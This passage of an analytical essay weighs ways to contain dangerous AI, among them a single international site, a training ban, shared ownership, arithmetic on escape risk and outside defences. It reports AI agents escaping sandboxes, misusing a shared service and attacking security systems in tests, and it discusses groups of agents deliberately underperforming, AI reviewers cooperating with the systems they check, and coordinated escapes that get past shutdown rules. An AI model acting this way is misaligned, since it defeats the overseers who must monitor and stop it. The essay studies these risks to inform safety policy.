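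A successful ban would give the site's managers a monopoly on what might be the world's most powerful technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which favours a US-led project with allies, concedes that such a project would reduce the number of leading projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a global project could become powerful relative to any single member country.

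Supporters reply that power over AI is already concentrated. Scher and colleagues expect that, on the current course, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, with little public oversight. A treaty body would at least have rules and several governments watching one another.

How much those rules help depends on how the votes are divided. In Forethought's plan the United States would hold 52 per cent, enough to win ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members. The other members could therefore block an American release, but they could not pass anything the United States opposed. This arrangement would help prevent reckless action but do almost nothing about American inaction. It also works only while the United States obeys the rules, which is why the plan includes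 the kill switches.

### One target and few witnesses

A single site would also be a target for every capable intelligence service. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* warns that a careless central project might damage national security more than leaving things as they are. An international staff would make espionage harder to prevent. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, asks how a "CERN for AGI" could prevent it if the project recruited worldwide and some of its staff had diplomatic protection.

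One site is still easier to guard than many. Suppose, for illustration, that a well-defended site has a 1 per cent chance each year of having its model weights stolen. If ten such sites hold equally dangerous models and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft each year is almost 10 per cent. A single site is then safer unless concentrating the models there raises its yearly chance of theft about tenfold. The defences it would need are still under development. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes about 50 participants whose tasks include working out how far today's best security falls short.

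An attack that destroyed the site could kill people and set research back by years, but unlike a theft, it would not release a model. A project that put containment first could therefore tolerate the risk of such an attack better than one trying to win a race.

The loss of outside scrutiny is harder to answer. Hugging Face discovered the July break-in before OpenAI did. Agents at a sealed site would be less able to harm outsiders, but fewer people would be able to notice a fault. The MAGIC plan would make this worse by compartmentalizing scientists' work and threatening them with prison for talking. Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that several independent research groups would probably make faster progress on safety.

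Secret projects have a discouraging record of oversight. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman did not learn of it while he was vice-president. A multinational site might be better overseen, because governments that distrust one another have a strong motive to look for misconduct. But their inspectors would need access to every compartment, so more people would know the secrets. I would be surprised if any design could avoid that trade-off.

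### Checking everyone else

Members would also have to be sure that nobody was running a secret project elsewhere. Miotti argues that this is feasible for now because one firm in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, one in the Netherlands makes the machines it needs, and satellites can see large data centres under construction. He expects it to stop being feasible as chips and algorithms improve, perhaps within a few years. His colleagues at ControlAI add in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that companies can move their work abroad, so national restrictions are not enough.

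Hausenloy and colleagues thought that cloud companies could do most of the checking at first, since they already track the size of training runs. Scher and colleagues think much more intrusive measures are necessary. Under their proposal, governments would find existing chips and keep inspectors beside them, and nobody could hold more than the equivalent of 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building.

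An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a small hidden cluster is not an immediate danger. But if algorithms improve threefold each year, a cluster of the same size could match that result in 16 months if it started a year later, and in about five months if it started two years later. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on better algorithms as well as large training runs. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to monitor them.

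Policing what scientists may investigate is a serious drawback of any plan, because it reaches into private conversations and is open to abuse. Counting chips is more like arms control. A single site would need both kinds of check as much as a complete ban would, because either plan fails if someone elsewhere builds a dangerous system.

### Shareholders instead of an island

Bostrom's "open global investment" proposal would leave AGI development to one or more companies, under government rules, and encourage people and governments around the world to buy shares in them. Rival countries would have less reason to race against or sabotage a company they partly owned, and wealthy investors everywhere would have a reason to oppose its seizure. The company would also spread its data centres across several countries to make seizure harder.

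His case rests largely on what governments would accept. He argues that treaties are slow, and that a shared laboratory would need enormous public funding and meet resistance from existing AI companies. He adds that founding a CERN for AGI would not by itself remove any competitor. Only a binding agreement to stop all other projects would do that, and he doubts the political will exists. If it did, he suggests, governments might be able to reach the same agreement under his own model.

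He also argues that shares would spread control more fairly than an American government project, which would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live elsewhere. He scores such a project at about 0.96 and world share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92, on a scale from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (total inequality). The difference is small, and the comparison gives little reason to reject an international site, which would not exclude everyone outside one country.

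Bostrom's profit-sharing plan is much easier to start than MAGIC, but it offers very little containment. He allows for strict government rules and even a single licensed company, but accepts that if several companies competed, the leader would have less room to pause for safety. Hogarth wanted to take the profit motive out of dangerous research, while Bostrom would use it to keep the parties in the arrangement. Which of them is right depends on whether the greater danger is conflict between people over AI, which shared ownership can ease, or a system that nobody can control, which shared ownership does not affect.

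### Prohibition instead of housing

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training above 10^24 FLOP, the same limit as MAGIC's, but with no exempt laboratory for dangerous research. The coalition would approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and people could keep using existing models. The halt might last for decades. *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's plan, aims for 20 years without superintelligence, during which countries would build stable institutions and a science of safe AI.

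The simplest argument against an exempt site is that the ban exists because nobody knows how to control the systems it forbids. Researchers at an international laboratory would not know either, and would have to rely on physical isolation. Scher and colleagues also want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once one exists, governments have to control every computer that could run it as well as every computer that could train it.

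Supporters of prohibition accept that it has serious drawbacks. It would forgo useful abilities, give up the American lead, hurt industry and risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors. It could also fail. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* notes that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably limited the number of nuclear powers, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired weapons. The world has survived those exceptions but might not survive one uncontrolled superintelligence. A single site with a ban everywhere else could fail in the same way.

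The disagreement is over whether researchers can learn to control powerful systems by studying weaker ones. If they can, they lose little safety knowledge under a ban, and an isolated site can wait. If some problems appear only in systems above the limit, a ban without a site either lasts indefinitely or ends with someone building such a system untested, and an isolated site would be the least bad place to build it.

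The two plans are similar in some ways. MAGIC would begin with models at the GPT-4 level and go no further without proof of safety, so in its early years it would resemble a ban combined with a laboratory. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting their ban, after alignment research has succeeded for years. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* also presents such a project as one way to end a ban, but cautions that it would reduce the danger only indirectly, by letting its members devote more resources to preparing for the danger.

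## What happens as the contained territory grows

An isolated site would start small, but each new model would need more machines, staff and deliveries. If the site did well, other countries or companies would probably want their own.

The contained territory can grow when people build more sites, put more machines and copies of a model inside one site, add permitted channels and staff, or run more capable systems. The first three mostly give the same hazard more chances to escape. More capable systems change the hazard, which makes past experience less reliable.

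### More sites

Suppose every site has the same chance, p, of an escape in any year, and that escapes are independent of one another. A site gets through one year safely with probability 1 − p. If n sites run for t years, all nt site-years have to pass safely, so the chance of at least one escape is

1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

Nobody knows p for an AI site. The table uses 0.2 per cent a year only as an illustration. That figure is close to the rate of reported infections in American BSL-3 laboratories.

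| Number of sites | Chance of at least one escape in ten years | Yearly rate per site that would keep the total near 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 18% | 0.02% |
| 50 | 63% | 0.004% |
| 100 | 86% | 0.002% |

With fifty sites, each has to be about fifty times safer than the single site to keep the total risk the same. Risk also accumulates over time. One site that stays open for fifty years has nearly a 10 per cent chance of an escape, which is a drawback for any plan that expects researchers to wait decades for a breakthrough.

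Real sites would also differ in quality, and the worst one can account for most of the risk. If 49 sites achieve the rate of 0.004 per cent a year and one poorly run site has a rate of 2 per cent a year, the chance of an escape in ten years is about 20 per cent, nearly all of it from the poorly run site. Improving that site would then reduce the risk far more than improving the rest.

The assumption of independence is unrealistic, because the sites would probably buy chips from the same few suppliers, run the same supervising software and hire people with the same habits. In the extreme case, fifty sites would share every weakness, and a fault in one would always mean an escape from all of them. The chance of any escape in ten years would then fall from 63 per cent to 2 per cent, because there would be only one set of faults. The expected number of failed sites is about one in both cases.

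If a single stolen copy of a model could do all the damage, then by this arithmetic fifty identical sites would be safer than fifty different ones. Different designs are better if the damage increases with the number of failures, or if the other operators would learn from the first failure what to repair.

Within one site, weaknesses shared between layers can only make escape more likely, because an escaping system has to get past every layer. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, takes an example from nuclear safety. If four independent layers each fail one time in ten, all four fail together one time in 10,000. If the same fault defeats all four, they fail together one time in ten.

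Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, give essentially the same formula for the many AI systems that one developer runs, but call it naive. One of their reasons is that developers may catch a failed attempt and react to it. If a developer shuts everything down the first time it catches an attempt, an escape happens only if some attempt succeeds before then. When all attempts have the same independent odds, the chance of that is

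P(success) ÷ [P(success) + P(caught)]

Suppose an escape attempt succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time, the developer catches it 9.9 per cent of the time, and otherwise it fails unnoticed. Over a thousand attempts, the simple formula gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one escape. With the shutdown rule, the chance is at most 1 per cent, however many attempts there are.

Running more systems is therefore much less dangerous if the developer stops after catching an attempt. In 2026, however, OpenAI's staff noticed agents misusing a shared service in May and again in June, and let the tests continue. Clymer and colleagues add that attempts are not independent, since a system that fails unnoticed may learn something about the controls. They suggest giving systems several failed practice attempts before measuring how often they succeed. The shutdown rule is also hard to extend from one company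 to fifty, because a company that catches its own model cannot switch off anyone else's.

### More machines behind the same wall

According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the largest AI data centre operating in September was Colossus 2, with an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers. That would be enough for more than 470,000 chips if each chip and the equipment around it drew two kilowatts.

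The number of agents is growing even faster than the buildings. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and expects slower growth from now on. At that rate, developers would have to cut each agent's risk of escaping by 78 per cent in a year to keep the expected number of escapes steady.

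Much of the increase in computing power came from newer chips, so a site can run several times as many agents without expanding the building. Inspectors who approved the site based on its floor plan would see no change, even though the work inside would have gone beyond what they approved, as happened at the Birmingham smallpox laboratory.

Larger sites seem to need less guarding per square metre, because area grows faster than the length of the wall. A square site 100 metres on a side has 400 metres of wall around 10,000 square metres. A square site one kilometre on a side has ten times the wall but a hundred times the area.

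This is misleading because leaks happen through the channels that legitimate traffic uses. The virus at Pirbright probably left through the drains, and OpenAI's agents got out through a service they had permission to use. If staff, cables and deliveries increase in proportion to floor space, the larger site has a hundred times as much legitimate traffic crossing a wall ten times as long, so guards have ten times as much to check per metre of wall.

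Operators can divide a large site into compartments, but the compartments usually have to exchange data, parts or people. A site with n compartments can have up to n(n − 1)/2 links to check, which is 45 for ten compartments and 4,950 for a hundred.

Few sites would need to link every pair of compartments. If all traffic goes through a central hub, a hundred compartments need only a hundred links. But a system that takes control of the hub can reach every compartment. The shared service in OpenAI's incident was a hub of this kind.

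Copies of a model can also do things together that none could do alone. Clymer and colleagues describe AI systems that pool their abilities, or that run hospitals and power grids and threaten to stop work. They also consider many systems trying to escape at once. This would largely defeat the shutdown rule, because hundreds of attempts could be under way before anyone caught the first.

Bad behaviour could also spread between systems, through a malicious message that each recipient passes on or an idea that many of them adopt. Both are most dangerous if the affected systems first behave normally for a long time, like a disease with a long incubation period. Developers can monitor and restrict messages between systems, and quarantine any system that misbehaves.

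Developers could compare the work of groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 AI systems to find out how much the systems gain by cooperating. Clymer and colleagues warn that the larger groups might deliberately perform badly, though they think a random sample of the outputs would expose the worst cases. But they consider ordinary safety tests impractical for thousands of systems at once, so a developer could have good evidence that one copy is safe and very little evidence about the safety of the site as a whole.

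### More people and more output to check

Any employee could carry something dangerous out, by mistake or on purpose, however good the walls are. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so each year (again, an illustrative figure), the chance that at least one does is 0.5 per cent a year at a site with 50 employees and 39 per cent at a site with 5,000.

Requiring two people for every sensitive action greatly reduces this risk if their lapses are independent. It helps much less if both believe the same false label on a sample or are rushing to meet the same deadline.

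Reviewers of the agents' output may be harder to add than guards because the work takes expertise. If the output of a site's agents grew to 4.6 times its original level in a year and the number of reviewers stayed the same, reviewers who had been reading everything could then read only about 22 per cent of it. The managers could have them check a sample, which might miss a rare but serious problem, or slow the agents down, which would leave expensive machines underused.

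Most developers would probably prefer other AI models to do the reviewing. These reviewers can keep up with the volume, but may share blind spots with one another or with the system they check, especially if they were trained on similar data. Clymer and colleagues suggest training them on different data and then measuring whether their mistakes coincide. This works well for unintentional mistakes, but is less reliable for detecting reviewers that behave well during the test and wait for a better opportunity to cooperate with the system they review.

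### More capable systems

The formulas are of limited use because p changes as systems become more capable. Clymer and colleagues compare the arguments for a system's safety to the reasons a robber might not steal a diamond. The robber could be an infant, could be honest, or could be in jail, which corresponds to containment measures such as isolation.

The paper rates isolation strong in practicality, because a leading company could set it up within a year without new research. It also rates isolation strong in the confidence it could give, meaning that isolation could make the risk of catastrophe acceptable without other arguments. But it rates isolation weak in scalability, which here refers to the capability and usefulness of the system, not the size of the site.

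The weak rating is for usefulness. A moderate rating would require isolation to work for systems that automate at least half of all intellectual work, by economic value, in one of the ten largest economies. Clymer and colleagues say isolated systems could not do this because most such work requires interacting with the world. An operator could try moving the rest of the work inside the boundary, but automating half an economy this way would require moving much of the economy inside too.

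The more familiar worry, that a clever enough system will escape, applies to controls in general. Developers test controls with a red team, a group that plays the attacker. The team has advantages over a confined system because it knows how the controls work, can try many times and can use AI assistance. But a system whose work people can no longer judge reliably may think of an escape that the red team has not.

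Turchin tried to estimate how capable an AI can be before confinement stops working. He compared a confined AI to a nuclear reactor, which operators keep at a steady level well short of a runaway reaction. He guessed that people could safely use a system equal to about ten people working together, and that a system equal to more than 1,000 would break most defences. He based the lower figure on how many people a boss usually supervises in a small organisation, and called it an "intuitive bet".

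The existence of some limit is more plausible than either number. A count of people does not capture differences in ability, such as those between a thousand average programmers and one exceptional one. Turchin recognised a related problem, that the danger depends on a combination of particular skills, knowledge of the world and general problem-solving. The count also depends on the number of copies. OpenAI's test in July 2026 involved thousands of agents, so it may already have exceeded his upper limit, depending on how much of a person's work each agent could do.

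For systems between harmless and uncontrollable, Turchin thought the number of uses mattered most. If each use of a powerful system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, people can use it 1,000 times and still have a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one. At a million uses, a catastrophe is practically certain. A 90 per cent chance of avoiding one over a million uses would require a risk of about 1 in 9.5 million per use.

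A single long task can also go wrong at many points. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to its persistent new model after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. Before restoring limited access, the company added monitoring that examines a whole sequence of actions.

A more capable system could still be safer to contain if it is less likely to try to escape. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test based on the hardest tasks from the July incident, in which models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56 per cent of the tests, while the stronger Astra attempted none.

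The large difference suggests that training can reduce the number of attempts even as models become more capable. But OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, and a model may behave better in a simulation than outside one. Less than three weeks after OpenAI published the result, one of its agents, which may not have been an Astra model, escaped from another sandbox.

### What the remedies cost

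Separate compartments limit how far one failure can spread. After the July incident, OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the permanent access that programs and people had. These changes delayed a significant number of research tasks until staff could move them to the new environment, starting with safety research.

Dividing a site into compartments does not automatically reduce the expected loss. If a site divides its contents equally among ten compartments, and each is as likely to fail as the undivided site was, there will be ten times as many failures, each a tenth as large. Dividing the site helps if the smaller compartments are easier to guard or if a partial loss is much less serious than a total one. It increases the risk if every compartment holds a full copy of the same model, because a thief can then steal it from any of ten places.

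An isolated system is less useful when it has fewer channels. Turchin thought a very well isolated AI might be good only for abstract mathematics. As a compromise, he suggested using a powerful system once to write a simpler program, such as one that searches for life-extending drugs, and then relying on that program. People would use the powerful system far less often, but they would still take a complicated piece of software from it to run outside. An AI like Vinge's prisoner could escape through that single output.

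Adding layers of containment helps less if the layers share weaknesses. Turchin listed about thirty measures and supposed that each had a 90 per cent chance of failing. The chance that they all fail is 4 per cent if they are independent, but 35 per cent if so many share weaknesses that together they protect no better than ten independent measures.

He also reported Yudkowsky's objection to multiplying probabilities this way. An agent capable enough to defeat one layer may be able to defeat them all, or may find a route around them. Multiplication is therefore more reliable for accidents than for a system that is trying to escape.

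Turchin estimated that building the whole set would take hundreds or thousands of people several years and cost billions of dollars, and a new kind of AI could make it obsolete as soon as it was finished. He also feared that owners who trusted the system would try more dangerous experiments.

At Chernobyl, some layers of protection were missing when they were needed. The reactor had no containment building of the kind common elsewhere, and the accident happened during a safety test for which operators had switched off some of the protection.

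### Growing only as fast as the safeguards

Developers can also wait to expand until their safeguards are good enough. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting development in AI companies' published policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" capability level, even if the company has no plans to release it. This rule makes sense for containment because a dangerous model can escape before its release.

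OpenAI applied a version of this rule in August 2026, when it suspected Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It put its largest planned run on hold and used smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and its own safeguards. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. The September escape followed within a month, so the requirements had not covered everything. But by then the company had shown that it could stop, and it was able to stop again.

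OpenAI has since made stopping a training run more systematic. Its September guidelines require a written safety argument before such a run, and a Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how that argument is checked. Someone from another team writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Several senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a serious alert in time.

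These checks address the alert dismissed in June and the shutdown that failed in September. By November, OpenAI had a way to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). But the reviewers all work for the company that loses money when a run stops, so the veto depends on their willingness to use it.

A company that slows down alone may also fall behind. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI companies would agree on the limits and relax them as safety methods and human abilities improved. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient.

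Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI described its September pause as having "a real competitive cost". The proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, but it does state that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. That is a good test for containment, because staff can stop a system in time only if they can tell what it is doing.

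OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. This could help limit the capability of individual models but would do little about the other kinds of growth. A company could keep a model at the agreed level and still run 4.6 times as many copies the next year, or build ten more sites for it. The score would stay the same, but there would be far more chances of an escape, and the copies might be able to do more together. A limit meant to keep the whole site safe would also have to cover the number of copies and their connections.

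### When the hazard is already outside

If enough people have a dangerous system, isolating the remaining copies protects very little. A model with public weights can run on thousands of machines whose owners have never agreed to any limits. Defenders then have to protect the things the system might attack.

Drexler foresaw this problem with replicators. His "active shields" would be spread through the environment, where they would find and destroy dangerous replicators much as white blood cells attack bacteria. Designers would build in restrictions to prevent the shields from being used as weapons, and would keep testing them in the laboratory against artificial threats until they won reliably.

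An active shield, unlike a wall, does not have to stop every escape. Suppose each compromised machine compromises R others on average. If R stays below 1, the outbreak eventually dies out, and each machine compromised at the start leads to an average total of 1/(1 − R) compromised machines, including the first. That is two machines when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until it runs out of targets. Better defences outside can therefore limit the damage from an escape even if they do not make one less likely. The calculation is less reliable for AI than for a virus, because a capable agent may change its methods when it meets resistance.

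Turchin proposed an "inverse containment system", which would treat the whole outside world as the box. It would monitor computer networks for unusual activity and have switches for turning off entire segments of the internet. Since someone could create a dangerous AI in secret, the monitoring would have to be everywhere, which would severely reduce privacy. Whoever controlled the switches could also cut off a city or a political opponent as easily as a rogue AI.

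Improving the security of ordinary software is a more modest way to protect the outside. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a short period in which AI can help people find and fix weaknesses before the ability to exploit them spreads widely. In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also talks about preparing for similar developments outside the company.

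Such repairs are useful whether the attacker is a person, an escaped agent or an open-weight model. They are also expensive, because many organisations run old software and have too little money to maintain it. Secure software would have protected Hugging Face better in July, but it cannot stop a system from giving harmful advice or persuading someone to act for it. Preventing those harms would require other defences, and nobody has a good design for some of them.

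Drexler's case for isolating replicators until a shield was ready also applies to AI systems that are not yet widespread. Designers of an outside defence need a contained place to test it against systems like the ones it is supposed to stop.
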